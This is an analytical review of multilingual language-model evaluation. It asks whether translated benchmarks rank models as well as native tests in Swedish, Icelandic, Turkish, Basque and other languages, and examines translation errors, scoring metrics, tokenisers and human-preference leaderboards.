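Size and reading ability capture a model's general strength imperfectly. A newer model is usually better than an older one of the same size, and a translated MMLU score would reflect that even if its questions had nothing in common with Swedish exams. Thellmann and colleagues partly addressed this by adding each model's English MMLU score as a third control. Six of the seven pairings still passed the F-test, the Danish one by a wider margin than before, and SwedishFacts again did not (p = 0.092). However, the three controls and the translated score overlap heavily, and 29 models are too few to separate their effects cleanly.

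The figures so far compare only model rankings, not scores. A Swedish clinic with a pass mark could not tell from them whether a model that scores 80% on translated MMLU would also score 80% on the Swedish licensing questions.

### Multiple choice against written answers

Unlike the other six tests, SwedishFacts is almost entirely about Sweden and requires a written answer. Thellmann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of these two differences.

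Kunz's own results favour the first explanation. She tested nine models, and the best got about a quarter of the questions right. EuroLLM, a European model with 9 billion parameters, got 23% when she asked in Swedish, as did an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that AI Sweden had trained further on Scandinavian text. Google's Gemma, with 27 billion parameters, got 25%. How much Swedish text a model was trained on mattered a great deal, and a test of American exam questions has no obvious way to measure that. With the extra training, the Llama model correctly answered 134 questions that the original had missed, mostly about people little known abroad, but it missed 92 that the original had got right.

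However, marking written answers introduces its own errors. Kunz checked whether the gold answer's words appeared in the reply. A model that correctly called Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach, but then listed teams he never managed, got full credit. The AI Sweden model got no credit when it answered an English question correctly in Swedish. Such errors weaken the scores' agreement with any other test, translated or not.

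Answer options also make questions easier in ways that have little to do with knowledge. A model can sometimes succeed by choosing the least wrong option, as *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) notes in its summary of earlier work. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) tested 18 open models on which figure or object plays a given role in the myths of ten cultures. With the same content, average accuracy was 0.67 when the models chose from ten options and 0.26 when they wrote the answer themselves. The models often had the local knowledge but could not produce it.

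The other experiment tested commercial chatbots on questions about the news. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that multiple choice overstated accuracy by an average of 11 points for Gemini 3 Pro and 21 for the much weaker GPT-4o mini. For GPT-5 on Arabic news, it overstated accuracy by 32 points. Because the overstatement varies by model and language, it can change how models rank as well as their scores. Here, though, GPT-4o mini gained more than Gemini 3 Pro, which narrowed the gap between them without reversing their order.

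### Gaps between languages on two kinds of test

A buyer who needs one model for several countries also wants to know how much worse it performs outside English. Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian (2025), in *Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models*, compared fixed tests with what they call functional tests in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. The fixed tests were Belebele and translated versions of MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems.

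The two functional tests are translations of English ones, checked by native speakers. CL-IFEval has 371 writing prompts with conditions a program can verify, such as how the reply must begin or end. CL-GSM Symbolic turns mathematics problems into templates. A program changes the names and numbers in a problem, such as one about buying apples, and calculates the new answer, so a model can't rely on having memorised the original.

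The six models were Aya 23 (35 billion parameters), Aya Expanse (32 billion), Gemma 2 (9 billion), Qwen3 (8 billion), Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All are open models, and today's strongest commercial models are far ahead of them. Cohere developed Aya Expanse and markets it for its multilingual ability. Among English, French and Spanish, the gap between its best and worst language averaged 5.9 points on the fixed tests and was 25.9 points on CL-IFEval. Qwen3's gap was 3 points on Belebele and 31 on CL-IFEval.

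Guessing explains only a little of this difference. On a four-option test it shrinks any gap by about a quarter, so a 31-point gap would become 23 points, not 3. Belebele was also easy for these models in the major languages, where they scored 79% to 90%, and an easy test leaves less room for a gap. But reading a passage and writing to instructions are different skills, so this comparison, like SwedishFacts, does not isolate the effect of format. Average scores were 15% to 24% lower on CL-IFEval than on Belebele, but only 0.5% to 3% lower than on the translated MMLU, although Belebele and MMLU are both multiple choice.

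The pattern also reverses in places. Qwen3's gap among the three languages was smaller on the templated mathematics problems (8.6 points) than on the fixed ones (14.4). When Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba are included, the gap between languages tends to be smaller on CL-IFEval than on Belebele. The results therefore support only the narrower claim that a model's near-equal scores on a reading test in English, French and Spanish are no evidence that it writes equally well in them.

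Rankings also differed between tests. In Yoruba, Aya 23 ranked ahead of both Aya Expanse and Qwen3 on Belebele but not on CL-IFEval. All the models scored below 32% on Belebele, close to chance, so their order there was probably mostly luck.

### How far the Nordic and Baltic result reaches

The Yoruba scores show why the results of *Gold vs. Translation* may not carry over to languages with much less text. Where models score barely above guessing, a translated test can't rank them, whatever its subject matter. Thellmann and colleagues covered five European languages and say that more distant and lower-resource languages remain an open question. Their 29 models are open, like the six that Ojewale and colleagues tested, so the study is a better guide for choosing among downloadable models than among the leading commercial systems, which are much closer in ability.

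All the translations also came from DeepL. Another translator could introduce different errors, which can make a question harder or easier. *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* (2025) reports that every model scored higher on a human translation of WinoGrande, a common-sense test, into Estonian than on a machine translation. Even a better translation of MMLU would not add any content about Sweden.

A Swedish hospital group choosing five of thirty open models for their medical knowledge would have got the same five from translated MMLU as from Swedish exams. A radio archive or tourist office whose users ask about Swedish people and events would have got a poor ranking from translated MMLU and should pay for a native test. The evidence is thinner for subjects between these two cases. Translated MMLU still ranked models well on the Norwegian quizzes, which are full of local material. Local subject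 matter is therefore a reason to check the translated score against some native questions before relying on it, but is not enough on its own to justify discarding the score.

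## Icelandic and Turkish: translation errors and word structure in test questions

Translated test questions can carry over foreign subject matter, such as American exam topics in a Swedish test, and translation into a morphologically rich language can also break a question's grammar. An English place name looks the same after "from" and "to". In Icelandic, according to *Killing Two Flies with One Stone* (2024), "frá" (from) takes the dative case and "til" (to) the genitive, so the name usually changes its ending. Turkish adds suffixes to a stem one by one, and *Turkronicles* (2024) describes how vowels change to match the vowel before them. The same suffix gives "sütçü" (milkman) from "süt" (milk) and "kuyumcu" (jeweller) from "kuyum" (jewellery).

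### Endings that give the answer away

WinoGrande tests common sense with sentences that have a gap and two nouns to choose from. One item says that a girl on a date ate fewer beans than meat because the ___ made her full. The answer is "meat", which takes some common sense to see. A machine translation into Estonian used the singular verb "tegi" (made). "Liha" (meat) is singular and "oad" (beans) is plural, so a model can find the answer from the verb alone. For *Estonian WinoGrande Dataset*, human translators changed the ending to "became full from the ___" and offered "ubadest" (from beans) and "lihast" (from meat), which both fit grammatically.

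Grammatical gender can do the same. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) gives the example of a gardener who used a shovel more than a rake because "it" was badly made. In German the shovel is feminine and the rake masculine, so the pronoun's gender shows which one was badly made.

Machine translation can also produce options that don't fit the sentence grammatically. The Estonian word "tõttu" (because of) needs the genitive, so "water" in "because of the water" should be "vee". The machine translated the options separately from the sentence and gave "vesi", the dictionary form.

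*Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks* (Semenov and Sennrich, 2025) measured how such errors affect scores on MLAMA, a test of factual knowledge in 53 languages that inserts names into translated templates such as "[X] was born in [Y]". In Russian, the verb must agree with the person's gender and the place name needs a case ending. MLAMA's template has a masculine verb, which is wrong for the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya, and the names are inserted unchanged. Semenov and Sennrich used Google Translate to translate whole sentences instead, then tested the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on both versions. With whole-sentence translation, the share of facts for which the model ranked the right answer first rose from 51% to 59% in Russian, from 58% to 67% in Czech and by 4 points in Ukrainian, but stayed level in Croatian.

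Anyone comparing the old Czech score with an English one would have mistaken part of the gap for missing knowledge. Case and gender endings explain only part of the improvement, though, because Vietnamese and Indonesian, which have neither, were among the languages that gained most. Whole-sentence translation also corrected badly chosen words.

### One wrong suffix

Some tests ask for a written answer and compare it with the gold answer word by word. Exact match requires the whole answer to be identical. BLEU, a standard score for translations, counts the words and short word sequences that the answer shares with a reference text. Suppose a test asks for the Turkish word for a fish seller, "balıkçı", and a model writes "balıkcı", with the right stem but the wrong form of the suffix. Exact match and BLEU both score this zero, the same as a word chosen at random.

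A character-based score called chrF gives partial credit. It compares runs of one to six characters. The two words share 6 of 7 single characters, 4 of 6 pairs, 3 of 5 runs of three, 2 of 4 runs of four, 1 of 3 runs of five and none of the runs of six. The average is 0.49. When the words differ in length, there are two averages: P, the share of the answer's runs that occur in the gold answer, and R, the share of the gold answer's runs that occur in the answer. *Out of the BLEU* (2022) gives the formula that combines them, usually with β = 2:

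chrF = (1 + β²) × P × R / (R + β² × P)

Here P and R are both 0.49, so chrF is 0.49 too.

Partial credit can also mislead, because a Turkish suffix can reverse a word's meaning. If the gold answer is "ormansız" (without forest) and the model writes "ormanlı" (wooded), precision is 0.49, recall is 0.41 and chrF is 0.43. The score hardly distinguishes a spelling mistake from the opposite answer. *Building Machine Translation Systems for the Next Thousand Languages* (2022) relies almost entirely on chrF because BLEU is unreliable for heavily inflected languages, but warns that doubled letters may inflate chrF in Oromo.

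The choice of metric affects translation systems' scores more than their ranking. In *Evaluating Multiway Multilingual NMT in the Turkic Languages* (2021), BLEU and chrF ranked systems almost identically when the output was in a non-Turkic language, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.92 for output in Turkic languages, but the same BLEU score corresponded to a higher chrF score. BLEU is therefore a fair way to rank systems translating into Turkish, but a poor way to compare their quality with that of systems translating into English.

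### Words cut into pieces

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into pieces, or tokens, from a fixed vocabulary. The Turkish word "arabaları" consists of "araba" (car), the plural "lar" and a further ending "ı", so a tokeniser that follows the grammar would produce "araba/lar/ı". Other tokenisers may produce "araba/ları" or "arabalar/ı". Poelman, Bauwens and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology*, checked tokenisers built for single languages against word lists with the correct divisions. The Turkish tokeniser cut at 34% of the true boundaries and the English one at 62%, though the two word lists came from different sources.

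Tokenisers also split inflected words into more tokens. In the proceedings of the European Parliament, dividing average word length by average token length gives about 1.1 tokens per word for English and 1.45 for Finnish. The difference is modest, but each tokeniser was built for a single language. One trained mostly on English would probably split Finnish words into more tokens.

The way text is split into tokens can affect the scoring as well as the model. *CETVEL* (Er, Kesen and colleagues, 2025), a collection of Turkish tests, scores multiple-choice questions by how well the model predicts the text of each option, averaged over its tokens. The later tokens of a long word are often easy to predict from the first ones, so an option split into several tokens can score higher than an equally good one that is a single token. Tests in which the model answers with a letter (A, B, C or D) avoid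 this.

### The audit of Icelandic tests

Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026), in *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, checked how common such faults are in the tests used for Icelandic. They examined 12 tests connected with the two public Icelandic leaderboards, one run by the Icelandic company Miðeind and the other by EuroEval, which covers 18 European languages. From each test they drew a random 10%, up to a limit of 250, which came to 1,736 items. Three of the researchers, all trained in both Icelandic linguistics and language processing, put every item into one of three classes:

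- Incorrect: a wrong answer, a severe flaw, or an obviously poor machine translation.
- Flawed: errors of spelling, grammar or vocabulary.
- Valid.

| Test | How it was made | Items sampled | Valid | Agreement between annotators (1 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag-IS | machine translation | 250 | none | 0.22 |
| MMLU-IS | machine translation | 28 | under 10% | 0.31 |
| ARC, EuroEval's version | machine translation | 112 | 20% | 0.39 |
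| MultiWikiQA-IS | a language model wrote it | 250 | under half | 0.71 |
| ARC, Miðeind's version | machine translation | 112 | 55% | 0.61 |

Reviewers rated none of the items in HellaSwag-IS, a common-sense test, as valid. Their agreement was low because they disputed whether items were incorrect or merely flawed.

ARC is a set of American school science questions. Miðeind's version replaced foreign surnames with Icelandic ones, so Louis Pasteur became Louis Guðmundsson in a question about the process he invented. One item in EuroEval's version is the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. Claude 3.5 Sonnet produced both versions, yet 55% of the items were valid in one and 20% in the other. The quality of a machine translation evidently depends a lot on how it was set up, so knowing which model was used helps a buyer little.

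The sample from the Icelandic WinoGrande contained no severely flawed items. According to *A Warm Start and a Clean Crawled Corpus* (2022), people translated the test set by hand and adapted or skipped sentences that did not work in Icelandic, which reduced it from 1,767 items to 1,095. Human checking also helped when a language model had written the questions. IcelandicQA, whose makers corrected the model's output, was much better than the uncorrected MultiWikiQA-IS.

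Tests based on human work can also contain errors. Belebele, a reading test, was supposedly translated entirely by humans, but most of its Icelandic items contained errors. In one, the correct answer is the country Turkey, but the Icelandic text uses the word for the bird. Another test takes sentences from Icelandic parliamentary speeches, corrupts some by deleting or swapping words, and has models identify the correct ones. Some of the corrupted sentences are still good Icelandic, and a model that marks them as correct loses the point. The original text came from native speakers, but nobody who knew Icelandic had checked the altered sentences.

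Ingimundarson and colleagues recommend avoiding machine-translated tests, especially where translation into the language is weak or nobody has checked the result. They give the same advice about questions written by language models. They also recommend involving native speakers, using more material originally written in the language, such as Icelandic school exams, and checking at least a random sample by hand when a test is too big to read in full.

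The annotators knew which tests were machine-translated, which may have made them stricter. The "incorrect" class also covers both wrong gold answers and clumsy sentences that a model might still understand, so the figures overstate how many items would affect a score. The worst tests have limited influence on the published rankings. EuroEval labels HellaSwag-IS, MMLU-IS and its version of ARC "unofficial", so their results apparently do not appear on its leaderboard. However, the parliamentary test is official, and Miðeind's ARC is one of only six tests on Miðeind's leaderboard.

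### What translation errors do to a ranking

The audit did not test whether the flaws change which model ranks first. Ingimundarson and colleagues ask whether a test with 20% severely flawed items is acceptable if the other 80% clearly separate the models. Simple arithmetic suggests that the ranking would usually stay the same. If every model guesses on the flawed fifth of a four-option test, two models that would have scored 80% and 70% score 69% and 61% instead. The better model still leads, by 8 points rather than 10, but both scores are far too low.

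*Estonian WinoGrande Dataset* lists the scores of 12 models on the English test, a human translation into Estonian and two machine translations. The simpler machine translation changed the meaning of 246 of 1,617 sentences, and the models scored about 5 points lower on it on average than on the human translation, but both versions ranked all 12 models in the same order. The English test ordered 4 of the 66 pairs of models differently from the human translation. Qwen 2.5, with 72 billion parameters, fell from 83.4% in English to 71.4% in Estonian and from seventh place to ninth. For someone choosing a model for Estonian, the flawed translation was therefore a better guide to the ranking than the English test. However, the models' scores ranged from roughly 50% to 94%, and translation errors would more easily change the order of models with closer scores.

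In *LAG-MMLU*, Etori, Kanepajs and colleagues (2025) found even less need for correction in Latvian. They translated 112 random MMLU questions with a free online service and had a fluent speaker fix anything that could mislead a reader. One question asks what type of ocean Columbus sailed in 1492, according to the nursery rhyme. The editor changed "zils" (blue) to "zilu", the accusative form that the sentence requires, and gave the three wrong options the same ending. The rhyme would still mean little to a Latvian. Six models averaged 71.3% on the raw translation and 74.3% on the edited one, and ranked in the same order on both.

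Etori and colleagues concluded that machine translation may be good enough for comparing models in a language like Latvian. Their data support this for the ranking of models, but the study is too small to show much about the level of their scores. Each version drew 672 answers in total, so the 3-point difference has a margin of roughly 5 points either way, and a gain as large as the Estonian one would fit the data just as well. A wrong word ending also matters less in MMLU than in WinoGrande, where the answer can depend on one word.

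Translation systems kept mistaking Giriama, a Bantu language with around 700,000 speakers in Kenya, for Swahili, so Etori and colleagues had a native speaker translate the questions instead. The models averaged 47.6% in Giriama, against 83.6% in English. Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, scored 83.9% in English and 41.1% in Giriama. A clinic in Kilifi County could not have predicted so large a drop from the English scores, and it had no cheap machine-translated test to run instead. Only one person translated the Giriama questions, so their wording may account for some of the drop.

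### Turkish tests built from native questions

Turkish has more text and tools than Icelandic, though *Resources for Turkish Natural Language Processing* (2022) calls Turkish "resource poor". Turkish tests have had similar faults. Ingimundarson and colleagues cite a review of 17 Turkish datasets, many of them translated, that found problems with coherence, fluency and cultural fit. Several groups have since built tests from Turkish material.

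*TUMLU* (Isbarov, Akhundjanova and colleagues, 2025) contains 38,139 school-level questions in eight Turkic languages, including Turkish, Kazakh, Uyghur and Crimean Tatar. Most are official or practice questions for university entrance exams. Native speakers checked samples and found that about 10% of the Azerbaijani questions, written by a community of students and teachers, were invalid or had a wrong answer. Questions written originally in a language avoid translation errors but still need checking. The researchers tested models on a smaller, manually verified set with up to 100 questions per subject.

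Altinok (2025), in *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca*, rebuilt GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, using text mostly from Turkish news, reviews, forums and textbooks. For the grammar test, a language model wrote three faulty variants of each of 3,630 textbook sentences. Human reviewers kept 6,686 of the 10,890 variants, which suggests that an unchecked synthetic test could contain many unusable items. Altinok left out GLUE's version of the pronoun puzzle for reasons specific to Turkish.

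Cetvel covers the widest range of tasks, with 23 that run from riddles and proverbs to summarising news. Some are translations from English. It scores some written answers by exact match and BLEU, despite the drawbacks described above, because its developers considered LLM judges unreliable outside English.

These tests compare models within Turkish and related languages, so they give only indirect evidence on whether their rankings differ from those of English tests, but the general pattern looks similar. In TUMLU, Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first and GPT-4o second in all eight languages, and larger models nearly always beat smaller ones of the same family. In Cetvel, most models adapted specially for Turkish did worse than general ones. Two Turkish companies' adaptations of the general model Mistral 7B were weaker in Turkish than the original.

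Cere-Llama, an 8-billion-parameter model with extra Turkish training, beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 at correcting Turkish grammar and at questions on Turkish and Islamic history. An English leaderboard would have put the larger model far ahead. Llama 3.3 ranks first overall on Cetvel, with an average of 34.4 against 32.5 for Aya Expanse, but Aya Expanse wins in four of the seven categories. Aya Expanse scored 4.5 on grammar correction, against 44.1 for Llama 3.3, and without that category it would lead by about 37 to 33. The overall ranking is a poor guide for a buyer who wants summaries or translations.

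Prompt format can also cause differences between models' scores. Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked tenth of twelve on TUMLU's Turkish questions with 59.1%, although it had scored slightly above GPT-4o on the 112 English questions in the Latvian study. On the same Turkish questions, it scored 75.0% when the examples in the prompt showed worked reasoning, which closed much of the gap to GPT-4o.

Even a sound native-language test can overstate a model's ability if it is only multiple-choice. The models answered most Crimean Tatar questions correctly, but when Isbarov and colleagues ran the models' written explanations through a language detector, it classified only a small share as Crimean Tatar. Almost all mixed Crimean Tatar with Turkish. A school that chose an AI tutor by its exam score would get one that usually answers correctly but mixes Turkish into its explanations.

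### Is word structure the cause?

Word endings that give away the answer and scoring that gives no credit for a correct stem are faults of the test, and even unlimited Turkish training text would not fix them. Researchers disagree about whether the models themselves are weaker in these languages because of how words are built or only because they have seen less text.

Pantelidou, Leivada and colleagues (2025), in *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy*, used invented words, which a model cannot have memorised. In the prompt, a "sottle" appeared in the garden yesterday and another one today, and the model has to give the word for two of them. For each of English, Spanish, Catalan and Greek, six models and 40 native speakers formed the plurals of 30 such words. One older model, BERT, failed almost completely. The other five did about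 as well as people, and better than people in English.

The researchers then compared two explanations. If accuracy depends on the number of speakers, models should do best in English, followed by Spanish, Greek and Catalan. If it depends on grammatical complexity, with simpler languages being easier, the order should be English, Spanish, Catalan, Greek. The models did best in Spanish, followed by English, Greek and Catalan. In the statistical comparison, the number of speakers fitted their accuracy better than grammatical complexity did.

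That conclusion rests largely on one pair of languages, since the two predictions differ only on Greek and Catalan, and the models' advantage in Greek over Catalan was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Many of the Catalan errors were in spelling. The plural of the invented word "fronja" should be "fronges", but both models and people often wrote "fronjes". Speaker numbers are also only a proxy for the amount of training text, and Catalan has an unusually strong online presence for its size. The experiment does show that good models can apply a regular plural rule to a word they have never seen. It tested no Turkish or Icelandic and nothing harder than a plural, so it can't show that long chains of suffixes are harmless.

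The earlier study *Counting the Bugs in ChatGPT's Wugs* (2023) included Turkish. ChatGPT did best in German, ahead of English, Turkish and Tamil. German has more complicated plurals than English and less text online, so neither word structure nor the amount of online text predicts its lead over English. The Turkish part had only ten invented words per task.

TUMLU offers a cleaner comparison because the amount of available text changes while the grammar stays the same. People write Crimean Tatar in both Latin and Cyrillic letters, and Isbarov and colleagues tested models on the same questions in each. All three models they compared did better in Latin. A large public collection of web text contains about 21 million words of Crimean Tatar in Latin letters and 2 million in Cyrillic. This is good evidence that the amount of data matters, though Latin script also makes the language look more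 like Turkish, which the models handle well.

Poelman and colleagues argue that earlier research cannot settle the question either way. They list six things that studies often fail to hold constant: the languages compared, how researchers group them, the tokenising method, the size of its vocabulary relative to the training text, the kind of text, and the measure of performance. They mainly criticise a 2025 paper by Arnett and Bergen on why models do worse in agglutinative languages such as Turkish and Finnish, where each suffix typically adds one grammatical feature. Arnett and Bergen found that the gap was no longer statistically significant among models whose training data had been adjusted for how many bytes each language needs, and concluded that data explained it. But their three experiments used different tokenisers and had only three languages in common. The remaining gap had a p-value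 of 0.077, which is weak evidence that no gap exists.

Another problem is that the usual measure, perplexity, depends on a text's wording. Perplexity is higher when a model predicts the text less well. Poelman and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a Spanish model with a perplexity of 20 on a sentence about playing chess. An English model might have a perplexity of 22 on one correct translation and 18 on another, so the choice of translation determines which language looks harder.

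They suspect that word structure does matter, because it gives a model more ways to continue a word. In their sample, a Finnish token had an average of 7.1 different continuations within the word, and an English token had 2.1. They did not test whether that number predicts how well models perform. To isolate the effect of data quantity, they suggest training pairs of models in each language that differ only in the amount of training text, and comparing each pair on the same test.

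## Basque: benchmark rankings against the judgements of native speakers

Basque has about a thousandth as much text as English in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) looked for the best way to teach a chatbot a language with so little text. They trained copies of Meta's open model Llama 3.1 on different mixtures of plain Basque text, English instructions with model answers, and Basque translations of those instructions. They then ranked the trained models twice, once by 27 fixed tests (14 in Basque, nine in English and four in Spanish) and once by the votes of Basque speakers.

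The voting ran for 14 days and was open to anyone who spoke Basque, though most participants had a degree and spoke it at a high or native level. Each participant typed a question, saw answers from two unnamed models and judged which had the better content and which was in better Basque, with ties allowed. If the two judgements conflicted, the participant was also asked which answer was better overall. The votes produced three rankings, for content, language and overall quality.

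The paper reports about 1,680 participants, while the project's web page, HiTZ's *Latxa-Instruct* (2025), gives 1,285. Both report 12,890 votes. The organisers offered prizes for activity, which led some people to vote carelessly to win them, and banned those they caught.

### From pairs of answers to a ranking

A model's share of wins would be a poor measure of its quality, because some models face stronger opponents than others. The usual solution is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, which gives each competitor a strength, θ. The chance that model A beats model B is

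P(A beats B) = e^θA / (e^θA + e^θB)

Sainz and colleagues estimated the model strengths, θ, that made the recorded votes most probable, then converted each to a score of 1000 + 400 × θ. GPT-4o came first overall with 1,188 points, and the original 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 came last with 722. That 466-point gap is a difference of 1.165 in θ, so voters should prefer GPT-4o's answer to Llama's about 76% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came second with 1,153 points, and GPT-4o should beat it only 52% of the time.

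The 21 models form 210 pairs, and each pair received about 61 votes on average. With that many votes, most scores had a 90% confidence interval of about ±15 points.

### Agreement between tests and votes

The average score on the Basque tests had a rank correlation (Spearman's rho) above 0.80 with native speakers' votes on content, language and overall quality. Four tests originally written in Basque correlated especially well with the votes: EusProficiency (language exams), EusTrivia, EusExams and BertaQA, which covers Basque culture and world knowledge. The average score on the English tests correlated positively with the votes, but the correlation was not statistically significant. The average score on the Spanish tests had no positive correlation with the votes, and some individual English and Spanish tests had large negative correlations.

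Sainz and colleagues conclude that Basque tests may be a reliable substitute for human evaluation, but their results contain one clear exception. Starting from the Llama version that already followed instructions, they trained one copy on plain Basque text alone. It ranked fifth of the 19 Llama models on the Basque tests, averaging 62.7%, but 14th in the votes. An otherwise identical copy that was also trained on instructions in both languages averaged 64.2% on the tests, only 1.5 percentage points more, yet scored 108 points higher in the votes. Training on plain text had made the model worse at following requests, but this barely affected its scores on the tests, which were almost entirely multiple-choice.

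### Why the English and Spanish scores failed

Of the 21 models, only the 19 versions of Llama 3.1 were tested in English and Spanish. Eighteen of these have 8 billion parameters and one has 70 billion. Among versions of one small model, extra Basque training tends to reduce ability in other languages. The original 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 87.2% on English school mathematics, while the copy trained on plain Basque text alone scored 68.4%. The original had the best English and Spanish averages of the 18 small models but came last in the votes. A few models like that would be enough to hide any link between English scores and Basque votes.

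Thirteen of the small models had been trained on plain Basque text and five had not. All five ranked lowest in both the votes and the Basque tests. The table gives the correlation, calculated from the published scores, between each test average and the overall votes, with and without those five models.

| Tests | All 19 Llama models | The 13 small models trained on Basque text |
|---|---|---|
| Basque | 0.89 | 0.67 |
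| English | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.78 |

The Spanish tests, which looked useless across the whole group, predicted the votes about as well as the Basque ones among models that had all read some Basque. With 13 models, a correlation of 0.67 could really be anything from about 0.2 to 0.9, so the column can't show which language's tests are best. (The English figures use averages recalculated from the individual test scores, because the averages printed in the paper don't quite match them. The printed ones give 0.36 and 0.71.)

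Much of the Basque tests' success therefore came from separating models trained on Basque text from models that were not. The natively written tests separate the two groups very clearly. On BertaQA's questions about Basque culture, the five small models not trained on Basque text scored 43% to 45%, and the other thirteen scored 62% to 66%. The English version of the same questions did so almost as well, which explains why it was the only English test to track the votes.

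### Choosing among unrelated commercial models

English scores may still help a buyer choose a Basque chatbot, despite this study's findings. Unrelated commercial models differ in size, data and training methods, and a stronger one is often better in both languages. English scores don't measure whether a model writes decent Basque, but a Basque speaker can check that by trying it for a few minutes. Among the models that pass, general ability probably matters more, and English tests measure some of that. This is an inference from one family of small models, since the study has no English scores for the two commercial systems.

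Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored higher than GPT-4o on all nine Basque tests with scores for both, averaging 85.5% against 81.5%, but voters preferred GPT-4o. The difference in votes was small, though larger than the margin of error.

The Estonian study by Lillepalu and Alumäe is closer to a buyer's situation, because its 12 models came from seven developers. People compared the models' answers to 57 open questions in blind pairs. School exams predicted their choices better than the other six tests did. The next best test was matching words to definitions, with a correlation of 0.80, while grammar correction reached 0.48 and news summaries 0.44. But Google's Gemma 2, with 27 billion parameters, scored 76% on the exams against GPT-4o's 90%, yet did better in the votes (0.64 against 0.55, where 1 would mean winning every comparison). Lillepalu and Alumäe did not compare the votes with English tests,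 so the value of an English leaderboard for Estonian is still unmeasured.

Agreement between test scores and human judgements can disappear when the models are close in strength. Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge (2026), in *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss*, studied three leading open models, each in a version that reasons at length before answering and one that doesn't. They compared the models' test scores with their ratings on Arena, a public website where visitors vote on pairs of anonymous answers much as the Basque speakers did. The correlation was −0.09 for a translated mathematics competition and −0.26 for INCLUDE, the collection of native exam questions. The reasoning versions scored far higher on both tests but often did no better with voters.

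With only six models, a true correlation of 0.6 would be compatible with either result. Wu and colleagues used 30 models of more varied strength and found positive correlations with Arena on every test, although the correlation for translated MMLU was only 0.30 to 0.47 across five languages.

Skorobogat and colleagues propose a different test. A model translates an English passage into another language and back, and an LLM judge compares the two English texts, so no grader has to be proficient in the other language. Six models' scores on this test correlated at 0.94 with their Arena ratings. That comparison used seven widely spoken languages, so it is unclear whether the method works as well for Basque.

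### Does one ranking fit every language?

Arena's main leaderboard combines votes on prompts in many languages. Moondra, Lanka and colleagues (2026), in *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading*, analysed 89,193 votes with a clear winner, covering 52 models and 116 languages. They fitted one Bradley–Terry ranking to all the votes, then separate rankings by language, language family and type of task.

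In the 15 languages with the most votes, some models ranked among the first few in one language and far down in another. In rankings by language family, the top five models overall moved by 5 to 14 places on average. Grok-4, third overall, ranked last of the 52 models among people writing in Afro-Asiatic languages, which include Arabic and Hausa.

Some of this movement is noise. The researchers ranked the models for any group with at least 50 votes, but 52 models make 1,326 pairs, so 50 votes leave nearly all of them untested. Among Italian creative-writing votes, for example, one Llama 4 model had beaten GPT-4.1 mini and o3 had beaten an Amazon model. No vote compared a model from one pair with a model from the other, yet the method still ranked all four. Differences between the languages with the most votes are more believable. A language with few votes has almost no influence on the overall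 ranking, so a Basque buyer who consults it mostly sees the preferences of people who write in other languages.

Moondra and colleagues argue against the overall ranking partly because they calculate that 72% of the votes cancel out, meaning that another voter made the opposite choice between the same two models. But 72% would also cancel under a clear ranking in which the better model won 64 of every 100 votes in each pair, because its 36 losses would cancel 36 of its wins.

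They also write that the top 50 models are statistically indistinguishable, since the first would beat the 50th only 53% of the time. The 53% figure comes from a 50-point gap on the Arena website in May 2026. In the data they analysed, the first model has 1,144 points and the 50th has 876. By the paper's conversion table, that 268-point gap gives the first model a 66% chance of winning. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, the chance would be 82%.

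### How many rankings would represent the voters?

The paper instead proposes a small set of rankings. A ranking "covers" a vote if it gives the winning model at least a certain chance of winning, such as 65%. From 389 candidate rankings, an algorithm first picks the one that covers the most votes, then the one that covers the most of those remaining, and so on. Five rankings chosen this way cover more than 96% of the votes, compared with 21% for the single overall ranking at the same threshold. Moondra and colleagues conclude that the vast majority of users fall into one of five preference groups.

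The result doesn't support that conclusion. A vote counts as covered if any of the five rankings agrees with it, so a vote on an English prompt can count because the ranking for Thai puts the same model ahead. Five rankings in random order would each agree with half the votes. Together they would cover about 97%, since all five would disagree with a given vote only 1 time in 32. This assumes that each ranking puts one model clearly ahead in nearly every pair, as rankings fitted to a few dozen votes tend to do. The researchers also measured coverage on the votes they had used to fit the rankings. A fair test would fit the rankings to some of the votes and predict the rest, using only the ranking for each vote's own language.

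The same method suggests offering users several models. Six models chosen to complement each other would satisfy an estimated 39% of voters, compared with 21% for the six highest-ranked models overall. Three of those top six are versions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, so they add little variety. The estimate has the same weaknesses as the rankings it is based on, but an organisation that serves speakers of many languages could test the idea cheaply with its own users.

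### What votes miss

People can prefer an answer that is wrong. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), annotators compared 2,205 pairs of answers, just over half of them in English and the rest in languages including Yoruba and Norwegian. They saw no difference in truthfulness in 72.4% of their judgements but called overall quality a tie in only 13.8%, so at least 58% of the time they preferred one answer without thinking it more truthful. A tie on truthfulness doesn't mean that both answers were true, because annotators may have missed the same mistake in both.

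The Basque votes on content share this weakness, since people who ask a question because they don't know the answer can easily miss a confidently stated error. Votes on language quality are more trustworthy because native speakers recognise bad Basque at once.

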